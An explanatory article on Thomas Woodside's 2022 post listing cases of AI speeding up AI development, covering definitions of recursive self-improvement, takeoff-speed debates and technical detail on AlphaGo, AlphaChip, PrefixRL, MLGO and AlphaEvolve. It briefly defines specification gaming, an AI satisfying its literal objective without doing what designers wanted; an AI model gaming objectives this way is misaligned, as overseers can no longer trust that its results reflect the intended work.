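# Thomas Woodside's "Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress" (2022)

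## The July 2022 post and its claim that self-improvement had begun

*Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* is a short post by Thomas Woodside, published in July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where the risks of advanced AI are a major topic. It opens by stating that "Recursive self-improvement is already here," and lists seven cases from 2016 to 2022 in which AI systems were helping people build better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to make better AI, which then helps to make AI that is better still. Woodside wrote the post to correct people he kept hearing use the phrase for something that had not yet happened.

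Woodside was a student at the time. In a comment posted as ThomasW, he said he worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, full time from its inception and then part time while he finished university. He has since co-founded the Secure AI Project, where he is senior policy advisor, and he was a lead advocate for SB 53, California's bill on the risks of the most advanced AI models, according to The Intelligence Horizon's podcast episode *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*.

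### Good's argument and the idea of takeoff

The idea of AI self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

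The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it and plausibly with inventing it. Yudkowsky applied it to a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine may design a better machine while each improvement is still harder to get than the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames the question in terms of a feedback multiplier, the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about. The idea comes from nuclear physics, where the equivalent number is how many new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium produces on average. If the multiplier is below one, the gains die out. Suppose that *w* units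 of work yield an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting the improvement then gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is scarcely more (for *w* = 1,000, natural logarithms give 6.908 and then 6.915), and the series soon stops growing noticeably. With a multiplier slightly above one, AI would speed up growth gradually, much as new technology has long done in the world economy. Yudkowsky was interested in a multiplier far above one, with quick returns.

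The first working nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, behaved differently on each side of the threshold. Each time Enrico Fermi's team drew the control rod out a little, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, the count kept doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down. The multiplier at that point was 1.0006. Yudkowsky offers this only as an illustration, since uranium atoms are not intelligent and nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons.

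Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly matching human abilities to far exceeding them. In a fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", progress speeds up abruptly. In a slow takeoff, AI's contribution and its effects build up over years. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise (reproduced in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). "Slow" is relative, since world output took about fifteen years to double when the economist Robin Hanson wrote about the subject in 2008.

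### What Woodside argued

Woodside credits earlier versions of his point to Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and "even" Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The post adds a list of examples and a complaint that people were still talking about preparing for "when recursive self-improvement kicks in", as if it had not already begun.

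Woodside grants at the start that his examples look nothing like the usual picture of one AI system improving itself unencumbered. People have to make each of them work, and he says human slowness currently inhibits a "discontinuous foom scenario". This claim is important to his argument, but he gives it only half a sentence. If human slowness is what limits progress, progress should speed up as people drop out of the work. But Cunningham and colleagues list several other things that could hold the loop back: computing power for experiments, for running the AI systems that do the research, and for training new models, as well as good data. Even a laboratory with no people would have to wait for its experiments to finish. Woodside never says that people are the only limit, though a reader could easily think so.

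Woodside's main point is that it is a mistake to dismiss what is happening today as not *real* recursive self-improvement and keep the term for a future event, though he grants that this may be tempting. He thinks the mistake affects how people prepare. In his view, there will be more self-improvement to prepare for, but people who are waiting for it to begin haven't realized that it already has.

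Woodside agrees with readers who find the examples underwhelming, and says that the start of an exponential often feels that way. That is true, but the start of a curve that flattens out after a few years feels much the same, and he adds no evidence to show which curve AI progress is on.

The post ends with a forecast that people will become less and less involved in developing AI as AI automates more of the process. Woodside says the change might feel sudden but would not be unprecedented, because it had already begun. He gives no dates or rates, so the forecast could be wrong only about the direction of change.

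### Whom the list was for

Woodside also kept the examples in a public spreadsheet and invited readers to submit more. He modeled it on a spreadsheet by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, that collects cases of specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies its literal objective without doing what its designers wanted.

A commenter who had shared the list with DeepMind's safety researchers saw several uses for it, including convincing sceptics, forecasting AI progress and working out how to slow that progress down. Woodside replied that he mostly had forecasting in mind. The work was spread over unconnected research areas, and he did not think that researchers were tracking it by default. He also meant the list as "somewhat of an outreach tool", but for people who already cared about AI risk. He did not want it to lead anyone to do more of this work by showing them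 that it was possible.

The commenter thought the danger was small because the examples were well known, but offered to delete a tweet about the list. They suggested aiming the list at researchers who stay out of safety work because they believe powerful AI is a long way off. Woodside saw no need to delete anything and agreed that published examples were not dangerous information. He was worried about people telling good machine-learning researchers who don't work on capabilities (making AI more powerful in general) to look at the list because human-level AI is coming soon. The researchers might take that as an invitation to start working on capabilities.

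### Whether the claim was true

Whether self-improvement had begun depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means, and people who use the term have never agreed on a definition. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sort the definitions by how much feedback each requires. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI's capabilities into AI development, and the note's examples include Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and LessWrong. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, both of Anthropic, reserve it for a process that runs without people. Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using it as a technical term.

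If any feedback counts as self-improvement, Woodside was right that it had begun. He even describes some of his examples as closed loops: coding assistants that may speed up the engineers who build the next coding assistants, and neural networks that help design the chips neural networks run on. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that this definition could cover nearly every technology in human history, and that AI has had feedback loops for a long time. By that definition, self-improvement was "already here" well before the earliest item on Woodside's list, so his claim was hardly new.

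In *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued that machine-learning models could bring bigger and broader productivity gains than other tools, and that the gains could keep increasing with each jump in the models' scale. This is a good reason to treat AI differently and to keep a list like Woodside's, but it depends on how strong the feedback loop may become, and the any-feedback definition doesn't account for its strength.

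That definition also uses the word "self" loosely. Yudkowsky's seed AI modifies its own workings, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an early AI that designs an improved version of itself. Most of Woodside's examples involve improvements to AI as a field, such as a network that lays out a better chip but does not become more capable by doing so.

The definition that asks for self-amplifying feedback is harder to meet, and Cunningham and colleagues give it an exact form. They work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which goes up when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones along two routes.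 They make the next improvement harder or easier to find; call that elasticity *s*. They also make AI more capable (elasticity *b*), and more capable AI finds improvements faster (elasticity *c*). The condition for what the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration is

*s* + *b* × *c* > 1.

When the sum is above one, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as the algorithms get better, even with no extra researchers or computing power. When the sum is below one, algorithms still improve, but their growth rate falls. As an invented example, if *s* is 0.5, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the sum is 0.9 and progress slows. If AI becomes 50% more useful to research, *c* rises to 0.75 and the sum to 1.1, so progress speeds up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *s* is well below one because ideas get harder to find, so the loop through AI has to make up the difference for growth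 to speed up.

The formula also shows why Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Even if an AI designs its successor with no human help, the sum can still be below one, in which case each generation adds proportionally less than the one before. Progress can also accelerate while people still work in the laboratory, as long as the acceleration does not depend on adding more of them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a closely related condition as a "reproduction number". In that paper, self-amplification begins when the whole research system, including its human researchers, crosses a stability boundary, rather than when machines reach a particular level of intelligence.

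Woodside's seven examples can establish that AI was contributing to AI progress but not by how much, and nothing in his post bears on the size of *s*, *b* or *c*. For 2026, Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9%. They add that the effect has been growing and do not rule out its crossing the threshold in the near future, and the METR note describes the calibration as very loose. Still, if agents that write and run their own code fell short of the threshold, the code-completion tools of 2022 very probably did too. A commenter under the original post proposed the word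 "subcritical" for the kind of self-improvement that existed then, which fits Fermi's pile before the last pull of the rod. The commenter also noted that the word presupposes a threshold.

The claim that self-improvement had begun was false under the most demanding definition. Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) applies the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". They thought the largest remaining gap was in judgement, specifically in choosing which goals to pursue. Woodside had already acknowledged in 2022 that his examples relied on humans, but he objected to treating that as proof that self-improvement had not begun.

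Clark's own usage shows how easily the different senses can be confused. Woodside had credited him in 2022 with already making the same point. In May 2026, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, so he plainly thought this had not happened yet. The same week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Anthropic's "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research and called that process recursive self-improvement. The statement "We are not there yet" followed in June, as did *Import AI 460*, in which Clark (2026) distinguished two meanings. The "maximalist" meaning is an AI that autonomously designs its successor, and the "prosaic" meaning is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories. Clark thought the evidence suggested, but did not prove, that this speedup had started at Anthropic.

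Woodside's examples are not enough to show that self-improvement had begun in the prosaic sense. Clark's evidence is the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers produce. Output per engineer was flat through 2024, and he dates the upward trend to 2025. By that measure, Woodside was about three years early. But the measure is crude, comes from one company, and would miss gains from better chips or cheaper cooling, both of which are on Woodside's list.

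Woodside himself seems to have become more careful with the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), the version of the list last updated in October 2023, puts it in quotation marks and presents it as something about which "some have warned".

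## The seven examples of July 2022 and how each works

*Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* lists its seven cases by date, which mixes very different kinds of improvement. In September 2023 a forum commenter proposed grouping such cases by whether AI improves the inputs to AI development (such as chips and electricity), helps researchers, takes over part of their research, or improves itself directly. Data-centre cooling, chip layout, arithmetic circuits and the compiler fit best in the first group, and each of the other three groups has one case.

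### Direct recursion: AlphaGo

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the only one of the seven that improves itself. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it towards the moves that led to wins. In 2016 DeepMind reported that the network trained by self-play won more than 80% of games against the network trained only on human moves.

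AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, learned without human games. Before each move, it searched ahead from the moves its neural network suggested, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected, so the next search began from better suggestions. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

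Self-play returns the whole gain to the system, but only as skill at Go. The forum commenter called it the most striking case of direct recursion, but objected that it had not generalised so far. This is probably because the rules of Go determine the winner instantly and without error, and most research has no comparable test. The objection is somewhat weaker now. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues extended self-play beyond games by having a language model set itself programming problems and learn from solving them, though they still needed a computer to run the code and check the answers.

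### Replacing part of the research: neural architecture search

A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design architectures for others. The controller makes one choice at a time, such as the height of a filter, then its width, then the number of filters, before moving to the next layer. The researchers' software then builds and trains this "child" network. The child's accuracy on images held back from training is the controller's reward.

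On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, the controller went through 12,800 architectures, with 800 child networks training at once on 800 GPUs (the graphics chips on which most AI runs). The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images. This was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar kind, although a 190-layer network of human design in Zoph and Le's own comparison managed 3.46%. They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that carries memory from one word to the next. On the Penn Treebank, a standard body of text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 better than the previous best. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is torn between when it guesses the next one.)

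This came close to being a loop. The controller was built from LSTM cells, the usual recurrent cells of the time, and it had found a cell that beat the LSTM at modelling language. But the method has no step that puts the new cell into the controller. The learned controller also came to look less important in 2019, when Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a form of random search did about as well as the leading methods of architecture search.

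### Aiding researchers: GitHub Copilot

Copilot, which GitHub released as a preview in June 2021, suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on public code. Woodside's evidence that it sped up AI engineers was that he found it helpful himself. Controlled trials since then have produced widely different results.

In the first study, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot averaged 71 minutes and those without it averaged 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and writing a small program from scratch is close to an ideal task for Copilot. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), Zheyuan Cui and colleagues pooled three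 field experiments on 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought they had saved 20%. This is a reason to be cautious about anecdotes, including Woodside's.

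METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these numbers probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, which is also making such trials hard to run.

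The tools seem to have improved, but the size of the gain depends on the task and on how well the programmer already knows the code. None of these trials measured whether AI research went faster. Copilot contributes to its own improvement only if its developers work faster with it and spend the time they save on making it better.

### Improving inputs: data-centre cooling

DeepMind's cooling system, announced in 2016, recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres. DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a centre would use energy under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would push the centre beyond its limits. DeepMind reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling.

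A 40% cut in one part of a system can be a small cut in the whole. Suppose cooling takes a tenth of a data centre's electricity. Cutting that by 40% lowers the total by 4%. A second 40% cut would save only another 2.4% of the original total, and eliminating cooling's electricity use entirely would save only 10%. If electricity is a fifth of the cost of running an AI model, the first cut makes the model 0.8% cheaper to run. The only benefit to the cooling networks themselves is slightly cheaper electricity.

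### Improving inputs: chip layout

Google has a stronger claim to a loop in chip design. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, predicted a "symbiotic relationship" in which AI designs better hardware and the hardware advances AI. Their method decides where the parts of a chip go, which they treat as a kind of game. A neural network places the macros (large components such as memories) on a grid, one at a time. A conventional program then fits groups of small logic gates around them. The network gets no reward until the layout is complete, and then its reward is

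reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density,

where each term is a quick estimate of how the finished chip will turn out. The network first practised for 48 hours on as many as 20 blocks, or sections, of Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, the company's own AI chips). It then had up to six hours for each new block.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their layouts of five TPU blocks with layouts by Google's engineers, who can spend months on a chip, and by RePlAce, an academic placement program. They called their layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. On all five blocks, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less than in the engineers' layout (by 84 picoseconds instead of 136 on the first block). But the total time by which signals missed their deadlines was larger on three blocks, and power consumption was higher on two.

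Google put the layouts into production. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, which gave the method its present name in 2024, describes its use in three generations of TPU and a general-purpose processor, and its extension by the chip company MediaTek for its own designs. The number of blocks rose from 10 in the TPU v5e to 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Over those generations, the reduction in wire length compared with Google's human experts rose from 3.2% to 6.2%, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. Neither percentage measures how much faster or cheaper a TPU trains a model. In the 2021 experiments, the layout network ran on Nvidia GPUs, so a better TPU did not make the network itself run faster.

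### The dispute over AlphaChip

The main technical dispute is over whether Google needed a learning system. The obvious alternative is simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help, and accepts fewer and fewer of the harmful ones. In 2022 another group inside Google claimed that annealing, properly implemented, did better than the neural network. Google declined to publish the study because an internal committee found that the data did not support its conclusions.

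In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published similar doubts after rebuilding much of the method. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that this was not a test of their method. They said the San Diego group had skipped the practice stage, which on one processor cut the time needed from 48 hours to 6. The group had also run 26 programs to collect experience where Google ran 512, stopped training too early, and used old chip technologies. Goldie and colleagues cite a blind internal comparison from May 2020 in which their method beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Licence terms forbid them to publish the details. *Nature* had reopened its review of the 2021 paper, and in 2024 it upheld the work and published an addendum.

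These were reasonable objections, and the San Diego group went back and dealt with most of them. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, have since rewritten their paper, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version in December 2025. They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of collecting programs to 256, doubled the suggested length of training and added modern 7-nanometre designs. On the one 7-nanometre test design that Google has made public, they got these results:

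| Method | Estimated wire length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.94 m | 55 hours |
| Human expert | 0.93 m | not given |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 11 hours |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 0.75 m | about 1 minute |

AlphaChip also had eight GPUs for this, while annealing had none. The wider comparison covered three other designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, while AlphaChip had less total delay in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. Cheng and colleagues also found that the reward correlated only weakly with the quality of the final layout. Among 30 good layouts of one processor, the rank correlation between the network's score and the final wire length was 0.40, and with the two measures of timing it was below 0.1, so a network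 can improve its score without producing a faster chip.

The new tests did support Google on one point, since the pre-trained network succeeded on the largest design, where training from scratch failed. The tests still used half as many collecting programs as Google had, though Cheng and colleagues cite Google's earlier work to argue that using fewer slows training without making the results worse.

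Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own invention, and Andrew Kahng is a senior author of RePlAce, which they claimed to beat. But the San Diego data and scripts are public, while Google's TPU blocks are not. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 results. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but criticises it for needing too many trials to learn.

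The evidence from public designs now favours the critics. Google's layouts may still have beaten those of its own engineers, as the company reports, but an older program that needs less computing power might have beaten the engineers' layouts too. If so, the TPUs improved, but little of the improvement was due to machine learning, and this is a weak example of AI improving AI.

### Improving inputs: PrefixRL

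NVIDIA's example concerns a much smaller piece of a chip, the circuit that adds two binary numbers. Each column of the sum may pass a carry to the next. In the simplest adder, the carry moves through every column in turn, which is slow but takes few gates. Faster adders compute the carries for groups of columns in parallel, which takes more gates and so more area. For 32-bit numbers, there are up to about 2<sup>465</sup> ways to arrange the carry computation, far too many to try.

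Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, trained a neural network to start from a standard adder and add or remove one node at a time. After every change, a synthesis program turned the design into gates and estimated their area and delay. The network's reward was the reduction in each. Synthesising a 64-bit design took about 36 seconds, and training needed half a million steps. With 192 processes doing synthesis in parallel, training took five days.

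At equal delay, the adders were up to 16.0% smaller than the best earlier designs for 32-bit numbers and up to 30.2% smaller for 64-bit numbers. The largest savings came at very demanding speeds, and over most of the range the 32-bit saving was 2 to 8 percentage points. In an industrial 8-nanometre process, which was not the setting used in training, the designs were smaller and faster than a commercial tool's adders at all but the tightest speed target.

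In an experiment relevant to the AlphaChip dispute, Roy and colleagues trained other networks using a simple formula for area and delay instead of the synthesis program. These networks' designs beat all the published rivals according to the formula, but some of the older designs were better after synthesis. AlphaChip's reward is an estimate of the same general kind. PrefixRL avoids much of the problem by running the synthesis program at every step.

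This example is close to a feedback loop, in which AI improves the chips used to train AI. NVIDIA wrote in 2022 that its Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, and training the 64-bit version of PrefixRL took 14 GPUs. But an adder is a small part of a GPU, so, as with cooling, a 30% cut in its area saves a much smaller share of the chip's area.

### Improving inputs: MLGO

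A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. LLVM is a widely used set of tools for building compilers. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to replace a hand-written rule that LLVM's engineers had tuned for years. The rule governs inlining, which means copying a function's code into the place where another function calls it. Inlining avoids the call and may allow further simplification, but the copies take up space.

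The network takes 11 numbers about each call as input and outputs yes or no. Trofin and colleagues trained it on more than 28,000 modules of a Google search application, with a reward for making the compiled program smaller. The program was 3.7% to 5.9% smaller than with LLVM's own size-saving setting, depending on the training method and the size of the network, and the largest reduction on any program was about 7%. Using the network added about 1% to compilation time. It still worked on versions of the software and of LLVM from four months later, though a little less well.

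Woodside included MLGO because PyTorch, a library that much AI research relies on, has a compiler based on LLVM. The connection is loose, because the network made programs smaller but not necessarily faster, and LLVM uses the hand-written rule unless someone building the compiler chooses otherwise. Speed depends more on decisions such as register allocation, which settles what values the processor keeps in its few fastest storage slots. Learned register allocation was still in progress in the 2021 paper, but in July 2022 Google reported that it let some of its large applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) counted two learned register allocators for LLVM.

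Trofin and colleagues deliberately kept the network from learning while the compiler is in use, because the same code should always compile to the same program. The network stays fixed until an engineer trains a new one.

### AlphaEvolve: one system, several of the same places

Each of these systems did one job, whereas AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve any program whose output a computer can score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which a language model alters some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the new versions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists its targets as data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code, which overlap heavily with Woodside's list.

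Google DeepMind reported gains from AlphaEvolve in several areas. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU. It made compiler-generated code for one part of a language model up to 32.5% faster. It also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine by 23%, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%.

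Apart from self-play, this last result is the clearest case of a gain that benefits the system that produced it, because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its programs. The 23% gain in one routine amounted to a 1% gain overall. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said one turn of the loop takes months.

People still do a lot of the work. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a programmer has to supply the instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator. Writing these can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

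## What readers argued about takeoff speed, 2022 to 2025

In the comments on *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, readers discussed whether its seven examples are evidence about takeoff speed. One reader pointed out that they fit a slow takeoff. In most slow-takeoff models, AI contributes a little to AI development at first, then 60% of the improvements, then 90%, 98% and 99.5%, until people drop out of the work. Woodside replied that he had exactly this in mind. The commenter Yitz thought the examples should count somewhat against fast takeoff, but wasn't sure what its supporters would have predicted for this early stage.

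One reader, who was "like 50%" a believer in fast takeoff, argued that fast takeoff predicts examples like these about as well as slow takeoff does, so the examples shouldn't change anyone's mind. The reader also disliked calling the slow view "continuous", because the word lets people defend a modest claim, that a straight line on a graph probably won't bend suddenly, and then act as if they had established a much bigger one, that powerful AI will spend several years transforming the economy while people remain in control. The complaint is fair, since progress can be continuous and still very fast.

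### The argument from Bayes' rule

Another reader thought the examples had to favour slow takeoff. By Bayes' rule, evidence supports whichever hypothesis gave it the higher probability. People who expected a slow takeoff predicted what everyone saw in 2022, steady growth with some help from AI. People who expected a fast one divided their probability between that outcome and a jump that had already happened, so they gave less of it to what came true. The reader accepted that someone who was confident enough in fast takeoff beforehand could still favour it afterwards.

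Some invented numbers show how much depends on that division. If the odds start even and what people saw had a probability of 0.9 under both views, the odds stay even. If it had a probability of 0.9 under slow takeoff and 0.6 under fast takeoff, the odds become 60 to 40 for slow takeoff. But the fast takeoff figure drops from 0.9 to 0.6 only if supporters of that view had put a third of their probability on a jump by July 2022. If they had put only 2% on it, the figure would be 0.882, and the probability of slow takeoff would rise from 50% to 50.5%.

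The fast-takeoff reader replied that no fast-takeoff model predicted that such minor productivity gains would lead to a jump by now, so the lack of one could not count against those models. The dispute depends on this claim, and the reply seems right. People who expect a fast takeoff usually place the jump at the point where AI can do AI research itself, and a network that decides when a compiler should copy a function is far from being able to do that. The Bayesian argument would be much stronger if AI were doing most of the research and progress still had not jumped. Its strength would also depend on whether supporters of fast takeoff had said in advance how much automation should be enough to cause a jump, and nobody in the thread did.

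The same reader also corrected the description of the slow-takeoff view. Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both expected a slow takeoff, thought growth would be faster than exponential, as it has been over the long run of human history.

Another commenter argued more narrowly that fast takeoff predicts fewer gains from AI before the jump than slow takeoff does, so any gains without a jump are at least weak evidence against it. They found it hard to dismiss this evidence when supporters of fast takeoff had made so few concrete claims about what would surprise them. The fast-takeoff reader answered that the two sides disagree about how sharply the curve will bend, not how high it is beforehand. This reader agreed that Yudkowsky should have worked harder to make concrete predictions, but thought Christiano and Cotra had not risked much either. The reader had once spent about an hour with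 those two trying to find a disagreement about the next five years, and found it hard.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) later used a numerical model to show that each of them was partly right. If the difficulty of building human-level AI is held fixed, a slower takeoff means that AI starts to help earlier. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays human-level AI by three years. This supports the narrower argument. But we don't know how hard human-level AI is to build, and if it is easy, it will arrive sooner and takeoff will also be faster. Early gains could therefore be a sign of either a slow or a fast takeoff.

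### "Subcritical" and the feedback multiplier

The commenter who called the loop of 2022 "subcritical" admitted that the word assumes a threshold, and a little arithmetic shows what that involves. Call the feedback multiplier *r*. One unit of improvement brings *r* further units, those bring *r*² more, and so on. As long as *r* is below one, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.2 the total is 1.25, so feedback adds a quarter to the original improvement. With *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *r* = 0.9 it is 10. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Increases in *r* can have a large effect even below that threshold, since going from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the total five times as large. The formula treats *r* as a constant, but if ideas get harder to find, *r* falls, and a loop that starts above 1 may not stay there.

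The multiplier also doesn't account for how long each round of improvement takes. If *r* is 1.1 and each round takes a week, a round one year later brings about 140 times as much improvement as the first, compared with only 10% more if each round takes a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this time the "generation time". However fast the improvements grow, capability can go to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

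We can't work out *r* from a list of examples. Suppose AI improves by 10 units in a year. If people produced 8 of those units themselves, *r* is 0.2, since 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10. If they produced only 5, *r* is 0.5, since 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10. In both cases researchers would publish papers about cheaper cooling and smaller adders, and someone could collect them in a spreadsheet. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how much AI would have improved without its own help. A longer list wouldn't tell us that, since its length depends partly on how much researchers publish and how many examples readers send in.

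In December 2022, Beren Millidge, in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, tried to estimate the multiplier from results in machine learning. The main evidence was scaling laws, formulas for how a model's error falls as computing power and data increase. They all show steeply diminishing returns, which suggested to Millidge that the multiplier is below one. The formulas also hold with nearly the same constants across many orders of magnitude, so the multiplier probably won't change suddenly near the human level. Millidge knew of no measurements of what happens when a language model trains repeatedly on its own output, and guessed, with 65% confidence, that the returns diminish. Attempts to use AI to design better learning methods had been even less successful, and Millidge knew of no automatically designed method in widespread use.

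The step from scaling laws to a multiplier below one is weak. Scaling laws describe how much computing power it takes to lower a model's error when the algorithms stay much the same. The multiplier depends on how much a better model helps people find better algorithms or obtain more computing power, and a small drop in error might make a model far more useful for that. Millidge recognised part of this problem, naming the link between lower error and access to more computing power as the primary uncertainty. The remark about automatically designed methods is also out of date, because Google now trains Gemini with a routine that AlphaEvolve sped up. Millidge asked readers for more evidence, and a commenter soon linked to *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, Woodside's follow-up post from the same month.

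### Davidson's model of partial automation

Davidson's post of January 2023 also links to Woodside's follow-up. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" meant that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.)

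In this model, AI speeds up research long before it can do all of it. Davidson guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%. A simple calculation gives similar numbers. If AI's share took no human time and people spent all their time on the remaining tasks, progress would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast in the first case and 1/0.6 = 1.67 times in the second. Davidson called the size of the effect "a massive uncertainty". In his simulations, AI's growing share of the research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

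Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three months at about 10%, shorter than a year at 25%, shorter than three years at 50% and shorter than ten years at 80%. He gave only about a 6% chance to a substantial break in the trend around the human level, so most of his fast takeoffs are smooth. This addresses the dispute over the word "continuous", because someone can expect no sudden jump and still expect the whole takeoff to happen within a year.

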